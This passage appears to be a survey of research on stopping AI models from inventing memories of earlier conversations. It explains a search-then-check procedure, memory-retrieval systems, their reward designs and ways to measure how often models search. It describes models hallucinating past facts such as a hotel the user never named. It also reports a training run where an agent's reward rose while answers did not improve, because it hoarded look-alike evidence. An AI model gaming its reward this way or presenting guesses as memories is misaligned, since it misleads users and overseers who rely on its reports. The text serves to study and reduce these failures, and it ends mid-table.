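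Researchers often check a judge by comparing it with a second one. Long and colleagues had another model regrade 200 replies and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.77 for whether a reply was correct and 0.70 for whether it was an answer, an abstention or a hallucination. This is fairly good agreement, but the published breakdown shows that all 200 questions were about real facts. The check therefore does not directly test how reliable the judge is on unmentioned facts and false premises, where the difference between abstention and hallucination matters most.

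A judge with high overall accuracy can still be weak in these cases if most of the answers it grades are easy. Xue and colleagues tested a judge on 1,920 answers whose correct grades they knew, and it graded 99.4% of them correctly. Of its 12 errors, 11 involved questions whose correct answer was that nothing had happened or that nobody had set a value. The judge also accepted two definite answers although the evidence for them was missing.

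Test designers can avoid some of this by having the model reply with a tool call, as in Kwak and colleagues' test. If the record contains no hotel name, any name in the hotel field is an invention, and a simple program can detect it. But the program would miss a hallucinated memory in the accompanying message. For example, a model might leave the field empty and ask which hotel the user means, but add that it hopes they enjoyed the rooftop pool in June.

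## How query-then-verify works

In query-then-verify, the assistant searches the record for the earlier fact that a text refers to, then checks that the result supports its claim before stating it. An assistant that wrongly books the Grand Plaza as "the same hotel as last time" has either not searched for the earlier stay or not checked what the search returned.

Several research systems carry out parts of this procedure to answer questions about long conversations or documents. Their developers mostly measure how often the systems find facts that exist, so the results are fairly good evidence of how well the procedure handles supported callbacks but weak evidence of how well it handles unsupported ones.

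### The procedure in five steps

1. Notice the callback. "The same hotel as last time" refers to an earlier stay, and nobody can make the booking without the hotel's name.
2. State the missing antecedent as a question that a search could answer, such as "At which hotel did this user most recently stay?"
3. Search the context, then the memory store.
4. Check that the result concerns the right person, event and time, and that it contains the missing detail.
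5. Reply. If the result passes the check, use the fact. If not, ask the user for it or say that the search didn't find it.

Checking a presupposition before acting on it is called premise verification. This is enough for "Waive the fee, as you promised yesterday", where the assistant only needs to know whether it made the promise. In the hotel example, the assistant also needs the name, which confirming the earlier stay doesn't provide.

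Suppose the user makes the request in June. In one version of the log, a message from March reads, "Back from Lisbon. The Harbour Hotel was lovely." In the other, the only message about the trip reads, "Back from Lisbon. Dinner at the Blue Anchor was superb, and only five minutes from our hotel."

| Step | Hotel in the log | Only the restaurant in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | The booking depends on an earlier stay. | The booking depends on an earlier stay. |
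| 2. State | At which hotel did the user last stay? | At which hotel did the user last stay? |
| 3. Search | "Hotel" brings up the Harbour Hotel message. | "Hotel" brings up the Blue Anchor message. |
| 4. Check | The user stayed there in March. A second search finds no later stay. | The user stayed at a hotel, but the message doesn't name it. Searches for "Lisbon" and "booking" add nothing. |
| 5. Reply | "I'll book the Harbour Hotel, where you stayed in March." | "I found your Lisbon trip and the dinner at the Blue Anchor, but not the hotel's name. Which hotel was it?" |

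The second search in the left-hand column checks for a later stay elsewhere. The restaurant message in the right-hand column is still useful because it confirms that the trip happened and lets the user see what the assistant found.

It is also the more dangerous result, because the assistant could use it to guess. If the Grand Plaza is five minutes from the Blue Anchor, the assistant might conclude that the user stayed at the Grand Plaza. It can suggest that as a possibility, but it must not report it as a memory. The next table shows where the procedure would stop this and other hallucinated memories when the log doesn't name the hotel where the user stayed.

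| Hallucinated memory | Where it stops |
|---|---|
| "Done, the Grand Plaza again", from a model that hasn't searched | Step 2, where the assistant records that the name is missing and has to search for it |
| "The Grand Plaza", because it is near the Blue Anchor | Step 4, because the message doesn't name the hotel |
| "The Marina", where the user's sister stayed | Step 4, because the message concerns another person |
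| "Which hotel was it? I remember you loved the rooftop pool." | Step 5, if the assistant checks every claim in its reply against the search results |

An unsuccessful search justifies "I found no hotel name in our saved conversations" but not "You never told me", because the search may have missed the message or the user may have deleted it. Even when a search succeeds, the claim may be false, because step 4 checks whether an entry supports the claim, not whether the entry is true.

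### Searching the raw conversations

In many memory systems, a model rewrites each conversation into summaries, short entries or a network of linked facts before anyone asks a question. This rewriting can lose details such as a hotel's name. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, tested leaving the conversations as they are and letting a model search them.

The REFIND system uses an agent, a model that chooses at each step whether to search by keyword, save results as notes, or finish. Each search returns the five best-matching turns (a turn is a user message and its reply), plus two turns on either side of each match. The agent can limit a search to a range of dates, and it has up to four rounds. A separate stage then answers from the notes, which keep the original wording and are in date order.

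REFIND ranks a turn partly by its own match with the keywords and partly by how well its whole conversation matches. If the turn ranks r₁ among all turns and its conversation ranks r₂ among all conversations, its score is

1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂).

A turn that ranks eighth but belongs to the best-matching conversation scores 1/68 + 1/61, or about 0.0311. The top-ranked turn scores about 0.0307 if its conversation ranks tenth. Including the conversation's rank helps the search find a message such as "The Harbour was lovely", which contains neither "hotel" nor "Lisbon" but belongs to a conversation that mentions both often.

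The check in step 4 has to include the date, as one of the test questions shows. On 11 March 2023, a user asks whether they visited a museum with a friend two months ago. The first search returns a visit to the Science Museum with a friend in October 2022, a visit to the Natural History Museum with the user's father in February 2023, and a lecture at the History Museum in January 2023. The October visit best matches the words "museum" and "friend", but it was five months ago. The agent works out that "two months ago" means January, searches that month, and finds that the January memory doesn't mention a friend, so REFIND answers "No".

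Li and colleagues compared REFIND with other systems on six tests containing about 2,800 questions. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the average score and the score on LongMemEval, the test made up of conversations between a user and an assistant.

| System | What answers the question | Average of six tests | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFIND | Repeated searches of the raw text | 58.2% | 51.3% |
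| HippoRAG 2 | A search of linked facts | 53.2% | 50.7% |
| BM25 | One keyword search of the raw text | 48.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | The model reading the history | 41.1% | 30.7% |
| MIRIX | Several specialised memory agents | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Mem0 | A search of extracted entries | 25.1% | 36.0% |

REFIND led HippoRAG 2 by five points on average but by only 0.6 points on LongMemEval, the test most like a callback. Most of its lead came from tests that use documents or lists of facts. Li and colleagues also took the other systems' scores from an earlier paper instead of running those systems under identical conditions.

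With the stronger GPT-5-mini, REFIND did much better on two small samples from LongMemEval. It answered 93.2% of 50 questions correctly, compared with 86.0% for the best rival, and 89.3% of 15 questions about longer histories, compared with 80.0%. A version limited to a single search scored 84.7% and 68.9%. These figures are imprecise because the researchers used the same questions in every run and one answer in the smaller sample is worth 6.7 points. But they suggest that an assistant should search with different words before it decides that the record doesn't mention a hotel.

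REFIND could cause a false denial because, once a search returns any turn from a conversation, later searches exclude that entire conversation, on the assumption that the rest of it is unlikely to add much. Suppose the first search returns the Blue Anchor message, and the user named the hotel forty messages later in the same conversation. The search returns only that message and the two turns on either side of it, and a second search for the hotel would skip the whole conversation. The exclusion helps on average, since removing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in the larger sample and 9.3 in the smaller one. But an assistant should probably search a promising conversation again before giving up.

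On the LongMemEval samples, the answering stage's instructions require the model to say when it lacks enough information, and the model receives a notice if the agent saved no notes. The published scores don't separate out questions with missing facts, so they don't show how often the system reports that it found nothing. In the restaurant case, the agent would probably save the Blue Anchor message, so the notice wouldn't appear.

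### Learning when to search and when to stop

REFIND's agent follows written instructions, but other researchers use reinforcement learning to train an agent's search decisions. What an agent trained this way learns to do when a search fails depends on how developers define the rewards.

Jiang, Li and Li (2026), in *MemRetriever*, trained a model with 4 billion weights to gather evidence for another model, which then writes the answer. One of their examples is a callback: "What was the name of the restaurant I mentioned last time?" At each step, the first model identifies what evidence is still missing and takes one of three actions. It can send several different queries at once when it's unclear where to look, send one precise query when a single fact is missing, or review the evidence. In a review, it scores each item, removes those that don't help and ends the search if the rest is enough.

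Let E be the collected evidence and G the set of facts needed for the answer. The reward for a search is

coverage of G after the search − coverage of G before it − a small charge for the query.

Suppose the answer needs two facts and coverage is the share of them found so far. A search that finds the first fact earns 0.5 minus the charge. A search that finds the same fact again earns nothing, and the agent still loses the charge. In a review, the agent loses 0.6 points for each needed fact it throws away. If it keeps every needed fact, it earns 0.1 for each item it removes, up to 0.3. When the agent stops, the answering model writes a reply from E, and the agent earns a further reward based on how well that reply agrees with the reference answer.

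An earlier version of the review reward shows how an agent can learn to make the restaurant mistake. Jiang and colleagues first rewarded the agent for keeping evidence that resembled the correct evidence in wording and meaning. The rewards rose during training, but the final answers didn't improve, because the agent filled its collection with memories that, like the Blue Anchor message, looked relevant but lacked the key fact. The researchers therefore changed the reward to count only evidence that contains a needed fact.

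The table shows the share of answers that a judging model accepted on two tests of conversational memory. DeepSeek-v4-Pro used the same three actions as MemRetriever but had no special training for them.

| Method | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| One search, five results | 80.5% | 77.2% |
| MemRetriever, trained only to imitate example searches | 78.5% | 76.6% |
| MemRetriever after reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 81.9% |
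| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 84.7% | 83.4% |

Training by imitation alone left the agent slightly worse than a single search, and adding rewards improved it. A much larger general model still did best, so special training seems most useful for making a small, cheap model search well.

This scheme doesn't directly teach the agent to stop searching when the answer isn't in the store. The researchers kept an example search for the imitation stage only if the teacher model judged that the evidence could answer the question, so no example shows a search that rightly ends with nothing. When the store contains none of the needed facts, each query slightly reduces the reward and coverage can't rise, so only the final answer can bring a substantial reward. That reward could teach the agent to stop without finding anything, but only if the training questions include unsupported callbacks and the reference answers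 state that the fact is missing.

In *All-in-One Memory*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train an agent to choose between searching the history and stopping. After each search, it either adds notes to its working memory or skips the results, then chooses again. A model divides the history into events beforehand and stores each event's original text with a summary, a short label and some questions the event could answer. Every note cites the turns that support it, which makes step 4 possible after the search has ended.

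A correct reference doesn't guarantee that a note is accurate. In one example, a user asks what Caroline saw at a council meeting about adoption. One of the agent's notes refers to the correct turn but reports a sign for a new arrival and an information building, details that come from another event. A program that checked only the reference would give the note a full score. The assistant has to compare the note with the text of the turn, just as it would have to check that a message about the Harbour Hotel mentions the balcony room.

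For this reason, Wang and colleagues train a separate model to score each action from 1 to 100. A note gets a much lower score if it attributes a fact to the wrong person or if the cited turns don't support it. The system averages the scores within each type of action, then averages across the types. Suppose an agent makes three searches and adds three notes, each scoring 90, but stops too early and scores 20 for that. A plain average would be 80. The balanced one is (90 + 90 + 20)/3, or about 67, so the agent can't make up for a bad decision to stop by searching many times.

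On LoCoMo, which scores answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, training raised the score from 55.8 to 61.0. The best competing system scored 58.7. None of the test's four question types is reserved for facts missing from the conversation, so the improvement is evidence that the model got better at finding memories, not at admitting when there are none.

The judging model is instructed not to give a reasonable query the lowest score merely because it found nothing. Rewarding the agent for stopping after such a search is harder, because the judge has to consider whether the notes are sufficient to support an answer, and for an unsupported callback they never will be. The agent also has no action for abstaining. When it stops or reaches its limit, it passes its notes to an answering model, which has to decide whether to ask for the hotel's name. *MemTrace*, discussed in the previous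 section, showed how strongly that decision can depend on the answering model's instructions.

### Copying the fact exactly

After a successful search, the model still has to copy the name into its reply correctly. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) found in *RecaLLM* that models can fail to do this when they reason between reading a fact and using it. They gave five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a long list of key-value pairs. The models found the value far less often when they had to work out the key from a maths problem than when the question named it, even though they usually solved the problem correctly. Even when the researchers inserted the correct key and the beginning of its entry into a model's answer, the model often completed the entry with an invented value.

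The remedy in RecaLLM is to restrict what the model can write while it is quoting. One extra token opens a quotation from the context (a recall span), and another closes it. Within the span, the model can only choose tokens that continue an exact copy of earlier text. It writes as usual everywhere else.

Let c be the searchable text, meaning the prompt and everything the model has written before the span. Let r be what it has written inside the span so far. The set of allowed next tokens is

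A(c, r) = {v : r followed immediately by v occurs somewhere in c}.

A model assigns each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. RecaLLM applies a logit mask, which leaves the logits of tokens in A(c, r) and of the closing token unchanged and sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, so that those tokens have zero probability.

Suppose the context contains "at the Harbour Hotel" and "at the station", and the model has copied "at the" into a recall span. The logits in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

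| Next token | Logit | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Grand" | 3 | 68% | 0% |
| "Harbour" | 2 | 25% | 79% |
| "station" | 0 | 3% | 11% |
| Closing token | 0 | 3% | 11% |

The model would otherwise write "Grand Plaza", but it can't because "at the Grand" never occurs in the text. If it writes "Harbour" instead, the next token must be one that follows "at the Harbour" somewhere in the text, and the same rule applies to each later token. Since every token extends a passage in the text, the finished span must be a continuous, word-for-word excerpt.

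Despite that guarantee, the excerpt can be irrelevant, as Whitecross and Rahimi acknowledge. If the log mentions only the Blue Anchor, the model can quote the restaurant message perfectly and still have no record of the hotel. The mask also stops at the end of the quoted span, so the model can then write, "so you must have stayed at the Grand Plaza."

The third limit is that the searchable text includes the model's own earlier writing. This lets the model quote an intermediate result, but if its reasoning already contains a guess, such as "probably the Grand Plaza", a recall span can copy the guess and present it as a quotation. An assistant that uses recall spans as evidence about the past would therefore have to restrict them to the user's messages and the search results, or at least show where each excerpt comes from.

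Training teaches RecaLLM when to quote and what to choose. After practising on 1,795 examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning on 20,000 tasks. Let F, A and E be its scores from 0 to 1 for format, answer and quoted evidence. The total reward is

R = 0.2F + 0.4 × (A + E)/2 + 0.4 × [√((A + 0.01)(E + 0.01)) − 0.01].

The last term is large only when both the answer and the evidence are good. If the format is correct, a right answer with the right evidence scores 1, while a right answer with no evidence scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.036, or about 0.44. A lucky guess therefore scores less than half as much as a supported answer, whereas grading only the answer would score them equally. The guess still scores higher than a wrong answer without evidence, which gets 0.2, so this reward reduces the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it.

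The method works well on its intended task. When the Qwen version had to solve a problem and then look up the result, training raised its score from 23.0% to 97.6% on shorter texts and from 7.5% to 86.3% on longer ones. But none of the ten categories of training task focuses on questions whose answers are missing from the text. The model can always close a span, but training penalises very short spans, so it isn't clear what the model would do after opening one to quote a hotel name that isn't in the text.

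### Checking against oneself

All these systems compare a claim with a text outside the model's weights. A different approach has the model check its own answer. In Chain-of-Verification, an influential version that Dhuliawala and colleagues published in 2024, a model drafts an answer, checks the individual claims in it and then writes a revised answer. This takes several calls to the model for each question.

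Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, instead train a model to make such checks as part of its normal output. Their method, VeriFY, uses training examples called traces, each with five stages. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", a trace might look like this:

1. The model gives an initial answer, "Sydney".
2. A stronger model writes a related question, such as "In which city does Australia's parliament meet?"
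3. The first model answers this question without seeing its initial answer. It says "Canberra".
4. It answers the original question again, now with the related question and answer in view. It says "Canberra".
5. A judge compares the two answers to the original question and finds them inconsistent, so the trace ends with an abstention.

The trace ends this way even though the second answer is right, because the disagreement shows that the model's knowledge is unreliable. The researchers keep a trace only if the initial answer was correct and the judge found the answers consistent, or if the initial answer was wrong and the judge found them inconsistent.

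Training on this trace as it stands would also teach the model to write "Sydney". VeriFY avoids this by leaving false stages out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces in order to make the example text more probable. If the trace consists of stages s₁ to s₅, and Hⱼ is 1 when stage j contains a false answer and 0 otherwise, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(token | everything before it), summed over the tokens of stages with Hⱼ = 0.

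The model still reads "Sydney", so it can learn how to respond to a wrong answer, but training doesn't make that answer more likely. A more cautious version leaves out every stage up to and including the last false one.

The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B on trivia questions. Knowledge probing, an older method, trains a model to decline the questions it previously got wrong.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
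|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| VeriFY, loss on all stages | 70.5% | 6.6% | 22.9% |
| VeriFY, false stages left out | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |

VeriFY cut wrong answers by more than half and lost few correct ones. The benefit of leaving out false stages is less clear than Altinisik and colleagues suggest. In all eight models they tested, leaving those stages out preserved more correct answers than training on every stage, but in five of the eight, including this one, it also left more wrong answers. It seems to make the models answer more often, which isn't the same as stopping them from learning falsehoods.

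Neither method can recover a conversation the model never saw, because a self-check, like rephrasing the request, adds no information. If one user last stayed at the Harbour Hotel and another at the Grand Plaza, and both send the same request with no earlier messages, the model is equally likely to answer "Harbour Hotel" to each of them, however many checks it makes.

A self-check can still reveal that the model is guessing. In the earlier invented example, the most likely hotel had a 12% chance and hundreds of others shared the rest. Two independent guesses would agree only about 2% of the time, so the model would usually abstain. The check works less well when the model has a strong default. If it chooses page 1 for 80% of requests for "the page we talked about last time", two independent attempts will both give page 1 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and the model will treat the default as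 confirmed.

The attempts may not be independent either. When VeriFY's researchers build a trace, they hide the initial answer from the model at the third stage. But a trained model writes the whole trace as one continuous text, so its initial answer is in its context when it answers the related question. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so the second answer could agree with an invented hotel, and the check would then miss the error.

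The VeriFY experiments used factual questions, which a model may have reliable knowledge about, so the figures don't predict how a model would treat callbacks. An assistant could still use a self-check as a reason to search. If its two answers about the hotel disagree, it should search the saved conversations before asking the user. The search is still necessary if the answers agree, as the example of page 1 shows.

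### Delay, tokens and privacy

Repeated searches take time. With GPT-5-mini on the larger LongMemEval sample, REFIND averaged 2.6 searches and about five calls to the model per question. It took 41 seconds on average in three later runs and 119 seconds in an earlier one. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the load on the outside service. The version with a single search made two calls and took 14.5 seconds. A 40-second wait may be acceptable when booking a hotel but not for a reply to a casual remark in a chat. The assistant can avoid most of this delay by searching only when its reply depends on a missing detail. A recall span adds almost no delay, because the computer works out the allowed tokens while the model is computing its next step.

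Systems that reorganise conversations in advance do more of their processing before the user asks a question. Li and colleagues cite a case where GraphRAG, a system that builds a network of facts, took 281 minutes to process about a million tokens. That can be worthwhile if users ask many questions about the same text. For a user who refers back to an old conversation once a month, searching the raw log probably takes less processing overall.

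Reading more search results uses more tokens and brings diminishing returns. In Wang and colleagues' system, a search that returned 5 events found 73.6% of the needed evidence and produced about 2,200 tokens of text. With 20 events, it found 88.2% and produced about 7,700 tokens. Going from 20 to 30 events added only 2.7 percentage points of evidence and about 3,400 tokens.

Searching past conversations also exposes material unrelated to the request. The message before "The Harbour Hotel was lovely" might be about a divorce or a medical test. REFIND returns neighbouring turns because they often explain what a short message means. Without them, its accuracy in the larger LongMemEval sample fell from 93.2% to 84.0%. Limiting each result to the matching message therefore protects privacy but reduces accuracy. One compromise is to let the search agent read the neighbouring messages but pass only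 the relevant sentence to the model that writes the reply.

Wang and colleagues warn that keeping events linked to their sources may increase the risk of improper access or disclosure. They call for safeguards covering consent, access, retention and deletion, and for a way to correct inaccurate memories. Deletion is harder when a system keeps several versions of the same event. If the user deletes the March conversation, the system must also delete the summary, the label and the prepared questions made from it. Otherwise the assistant may still name the Harbour Hotel in June, and neither the user nor the assistant can check the claim against the original message.

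## Measuring how often models look, and whether looking helps

Query-then-verify can prevent a hallucinated memory only if the model searches. The query rate is the share of test items on which the model searches the record before answering. Researchers should calculate it separately for supported callbacks, unsupported callbacks and controls (messages without a callback). In the examples below, the saved conversations are outside the context, so the model can read them only by searching.

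| Test item | Message | Saved conversations | What a search achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported callback | "Book the same hotel as last time." | They name the Harbour Hotel. | It can find the hotel. |
| Unsupported callback | "Book the same hotel as last time." | They name no hotel. | It gives the assistant a reason to ask. |
| Control | "Book the Harbour Hotel for Friday." | They may or may not name a hotel. | Nothing useful |

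The model can't tell the two callbacks apart before it searches, so its query rates on them should differ only by chance. A larger difference means the test contains a clue, perhaps because the researchers worded the supported callbacks more precisely. If the hotel's name is already in the context, the model has no more need to search than it does for a control, so researchers should count such callbacks separately.

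A model that searched before every reply would score 100% on both kinds of callback, and only the controls would show that it also searched when it didn't need to. Messages like the controls are by far the most common in at least one real setting. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) released 27,218 messages from ten people's conversations with an AI companion. In a random sample of 1,169 of the users' messages, only 40 (3.4%) depended on anything outside the current thread.

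Suppose a model searches in response to 90% of the messages that need the past and 10% of those that don't. In a test with equal numbers of each, one in ten of its searches would be needless. But in 1,000 messages like those in the sample, only 34 need the past. The model would search for about 31 of those and about 97 of the other 966, so about three quarters of its searches would be needless. The proportion of messages that need the past could be quite different for other assistants, since two of the ten people in the sample account for 73% of the messages, and people may refer back more often at work than in a chat with a companion.

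Needless searches can also make replies worse. Behnam and colleagues had a model reply to 554 messages that needed nothing from the past. The model brought up the past in 60.8% of replies when the researchers supplied ten earlier messages without regard to the current one, and in none when it had no earlier messages.

### What counts as a search

An assistant may call several tools before it replies, and many of those calls are unrelated to the record. A test could classify the calls for the hotel request like this.

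| What the assistant does | Counts as a query? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the saved conversations for "hotel stay", then replies | Yes | The search could find the name before the assistant states it. |
| Searches the saved conversations for "last time" | No | The query omits what the assistant needs to find. |
| Searches a booking site for hotels in Lisbon | No | The site isn't part of the record. |
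| Books the Grand Plaza, then searches the saved conversations | No | The assistant has already made its claim. |

The second row is debatable, because a search that compares meanings might still find the right conversation. But poor queries are a real problem. *Scalaris* (2026), which evaluated two memory systems on real conversations with an assistant, found that neither consistently identified what a follow-up message referred to before searching. One of the systems often failed to recall the assistant's earlier replies, so the assistant kept calling outside tools for information it had already fetched. If researchers counted every tool call as a query, these repeated calls would raise the query rate.

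Some systems search automatically before the model writes anything. Their query rate is 100% by design, so it doesn't measure how well the model recognises a callback. For these systems, researchers can instead measure how often the model searches again when the first results lack the answer.

### How the query rate affects the hallucination rate

For unsupported callbacks, let Q be the query rate, h1 the hallucination rate when the model has searched, and h0 the rate when it hasn't. The overall hallucination rate H is then

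H = Q·h1 + (1 − Q)·h0.

This is a weighted average, so it always holds if all four figures come from the same set of unsupported callbacks. A rate like the one in *HaluMem* (2025) could not be used here because it is a share of all questions.

The numbers in this table are invented, with h1 = 5% and h0 = 50%.

| Q | From callbacks with a search | From callbacks without one | H |
|---|---|---|---|
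| 60% | 0.6 × 5% = 3% | 0.4 × 50% = 20% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% | 0.1 × 50% = 5% | 9.5% |

The table shows a large benefit from more searching, assuming that h1 and h0 stay the same when Q rises. They may change, because a model that chooses when to search may choose the easier callbacks.

Another hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. A test has 200 unsupported callbacks, half of them plain, such as "the same hotel as last time", and half less obvious, such as "my usual hotel". Suppose the model invents a hotel for 10% of the plain callbacks and 60% of the less obvious ones whether it searches or not, so searching has no effect. It searches in response to 90 of the plain callbacks and 30 of the less obvious ones.

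| Callbacks | Inventions after a search | Inventions without a search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9 of 90 | 1 of 10 |
| Less obvious | 18 of 30 | 42 of 70 |
| All | 27 of 120 (22.5%) | 43 of 80 (53.8%) |

Searching seems to cut the hallucination rate by more than half, but H would stay at 35% even if the model searched every time. The bias can also make searching look harmful. A model that searches mainly when a callback is difficult could invent facts more often when it searches than when it doesn't, even if every search helped.

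### Assigning searches at random

Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling when the model can search. They randomly assign the test items to three groups, in which the model has no search tool, may search, or must search. Everything else stays the same, including the model's permission to say that it doesn't know. Random assignment spreads plain and less obvious callbacks evenly across the groups, apart from chance. In the example above, H would be about 35% in all three groups, so researchers would see that searching had no effect.

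Existing systems show how to set up the last two groups. *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark for conversational memory, gives the model a search tool but tells it to answer immediately if it can do so without searching. In REFIND, the search system described in the previous section, Li and colleagues tell one agent to gather evidence and leave the answer to a later stage. *MemUse* (2026), another memory benchmark, allowed one assistant only to search its memory and send messages, so that it would consult the memory. A model with these limits could still send a message without searching first, so the software in the must-search group should reject any reply that doesn't follow a relevant search.

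Comparing the no-tool group with the must-search group measures the effect of searching. Comparing the no-tool group with the may-search group measures the effect of offering a tool, which matters to a developer deciding whether to add one. The researchers must count every callback in its assigned group, including those where the model didn't use the optional tool. If they dropped those, the model's behavior would again determine which callbacks were included.

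They can still estimate how much the optional searches helped, provided that offering the tool affects replies only by leading to searches. The average reduction for the callbacks the model searched for is then

(H without a tool − H with an optional tool) / Q.

If H falls from 40% to 25% when the tool is available, and the model uses it for 60% of the callbacks, the reduction for those callbacks is 15/0.6 = 25 percentage points. These numbers are also invented.

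Unlike a patient who has taken a drug in a medical trial, a model carries nothing over from one run to the next unless software supplies it, so researchers can test every callback under all three conditions. Differences between callbacks then can't distort the comparison, although the model's replies will still vary from run to run.

The earlier messages must also look the same in every condition. When Behnam and colleagues labelled keyword search results as "retrieved memories" rather than as earlier turns from the chat, the model brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often. If only the must-search group saw the "retrieved memories" label, part of the apparent effect of searching would come from the label.

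Finally, the test needs enough callbacks. Suppose a model invents a hotel for 46 of 200 unsupported callbacks, a rate of 23%. An approximate 95% interval for a rate p measured on n independent items is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here that is 0.23 ± 1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77/200), or 23% ± 6 points, so the true rate is probably between 17% and 29%. The approximation is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. If the model invented nothing, the formula would give an interval of zero width, but by the limit given earlier, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

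The interval for h0 can be much wider than the one for H. If the model searches for 90% of the 200 callbacks, only 20 remain for estimating h0. Ten inventions among those 20 would give a rate of 50%, but the interval would run from 28% to 72%. A no-tool group avoids this problem because the model cannot search for any of the callbacks in it.

### Recognising when a search is needed

No published study appears to report both rates on callbacks, or to compare the same model with and without a search tool on facts that a user never mentioned. The tests below use other tasks, most of which have an answer to find, so they are better evidence about when models search and whether searching helps them find facts than about whether it stops them from inventing a memory.

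Behnam and colleagues come closest to measuring query rates on real messages. They showed a language model a user's message and the three before it, and asked whether the reply would need anything from further back. They measured the probability that the model ranked a message that needed the earlier conversation above one that didn't, where guessing would score 0.5. The model scored between 0.53 and 0.60, depending on the comparison. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 6 of the 40 messages that needed the earlier conversation and 40 that didn't, so 13% of its flags were correct.

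A detector that also saw three search results scored 0.80 on questions written for a test and 0.55 on real messages. Behnam and colleagues say this is because the test questions share more words with their evidence than messages in a conversation do. A query rate measured on questions like "Which hotel did I stay at in March?" may therefore be far higher than the rate on messages that mention "my usual hotel".

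The study's results also show that the benefit of searching depends heavily on what the search returns. The researchers scored replies from 0 to 2 by how closely their content matched a reference reply. For 167 messages whose reference replies depended on earlier material, replacing the three latest messages with the correct earlier ones raised the score by 0.455. But across all messages, using ten earlier messages chosen by keyword search produced scores 0.189 lower than using the ten most recent ones. The study doesn't report a hallucination rate, and its callbacks all refer to a past that exists.

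Training can reduce needless searches for factual questions. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion weights using a method called CARL. Part of the model estimates the probability of a correct final answer before and after each search, and the change in that estimate is the reward for the search. If the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the reward is 0.4. If it stays at 0.9, the reward is zero, so the model gradually learns to answer such questions directly.

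The table compares CARL with two versions of an earlier training method, Search-R1, and with an untrained model told to use tools every time. All use the 7-billion-weight model. A question counts as not needing a search if the original model answered it correctly at least once in five attempts without tools.

| Method | Used tools when not needed | Used tools when needed | Correct when not needed |
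|---|---|---|---|
| CARL | 39% | 98% | 87% |
| Search-R1 (PPO) | 83% | 95% | 77% |
| Search-R1 (GRPO) | 88% | 96% | 75% |
| Told to use tools | 100% | 100% | 72% |

CARL used tools far less often when they weren't needed, while still using them for questions that required them. The methods that searched more on the easy questions answered fewer of them correctly, but the extra searches may not have caused the errors, because the methods differ in other ways. The approach may be hard to transfer to callbacks, because a model can learn that it knows the capital of France but can't tell from its weights whether a user's saved conversations name a hotel.

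### Comparing models with and without a search

Kumar and colleagues also report that CARL reduces hallucination on questions the original model couldn't answer without tools, because the trained model uses a tool instead of making up an answer. Some of this improvement probably came from finding the right answer, since a search could answer these questions. When the user never named a hotel, there is no answer to find, so the model can improve only by inventing less and asking more.

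Requiring a search made little difference to accuracy in the same study. The untrained 7-billion-weight model averaged 22.9% correct on three sets of factual questions when told to use tools every time, and 22.7% when it could choose. Poor search results may be one reason. Irrelevant results accounted for 48% of CARL's remaining errors on the hardest set, and using a commercial search engine raised its score there from 30.4% to 45.0%.

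*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests memory of the long logs that AI agents produce while browsing websites, writing code or playing games. The paper's own agent always starts by automatically searching for the five most similar entries. It then judges whether these are enough and, if not, can use one of two further tools. One follows links between related events, and the other searches for keywords and can count matches across the whole log.

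In a random sample of 200 questions, the agent followed links for 10.0% and used the keyword tool for 23.5%. The true rate for the keyword tool is probably between 18% and 29%. An automatic search had already run, so these figures measure how often the agent looked further after its first results, not the query rate as defined here.

Without the two tools, accuracy fell from 57% to 44%. The agent used them for at most a third of the sampled questions. If removing them affected only those questions, accuracy on them must have fallen by almost 40 percentage points (13/0.335), so the extra searches seem to have helped a lot where the agent chose to make them. The calculation is rough because the accuracy figures cover all 2,496 questions, not just the sample. Every question had an answer in the log, so the study can't show whether a further search would make the agent more willing to admit that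 it had found nothing.

Researchers can also build lookups into training. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, moved facts from Wikipedia text into a database and trained models to look them up. To write Napoleon's date of birth, the model first requests the entry for "Napoleon" and "Birth Date". Training leaves the returned values out of the loss, which discourages the model from memorising them. These models wrote a larger share of correct facts than models of the same size trained on the same text without lookups. One with 382 million weights matched the factual precision of Llama 2 with 7 billion.

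This is a controlled comparison, but the two groups of models learned different things, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers gave an existing assistant a search tool. The database rejects a request if no entry is similar enough, so software can detect that the lookup has failed. This would be useful for callbacks, because an assistant could respond to the failure by asking the user.

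### More searching, worse answers

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether several searches help more than one, using six agents and 830 difficult questions. All the agents used the same search engine and collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the documents that contained enough information to answer each question.

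| Agent | Correct answers | Share of the marked documents found | Median searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
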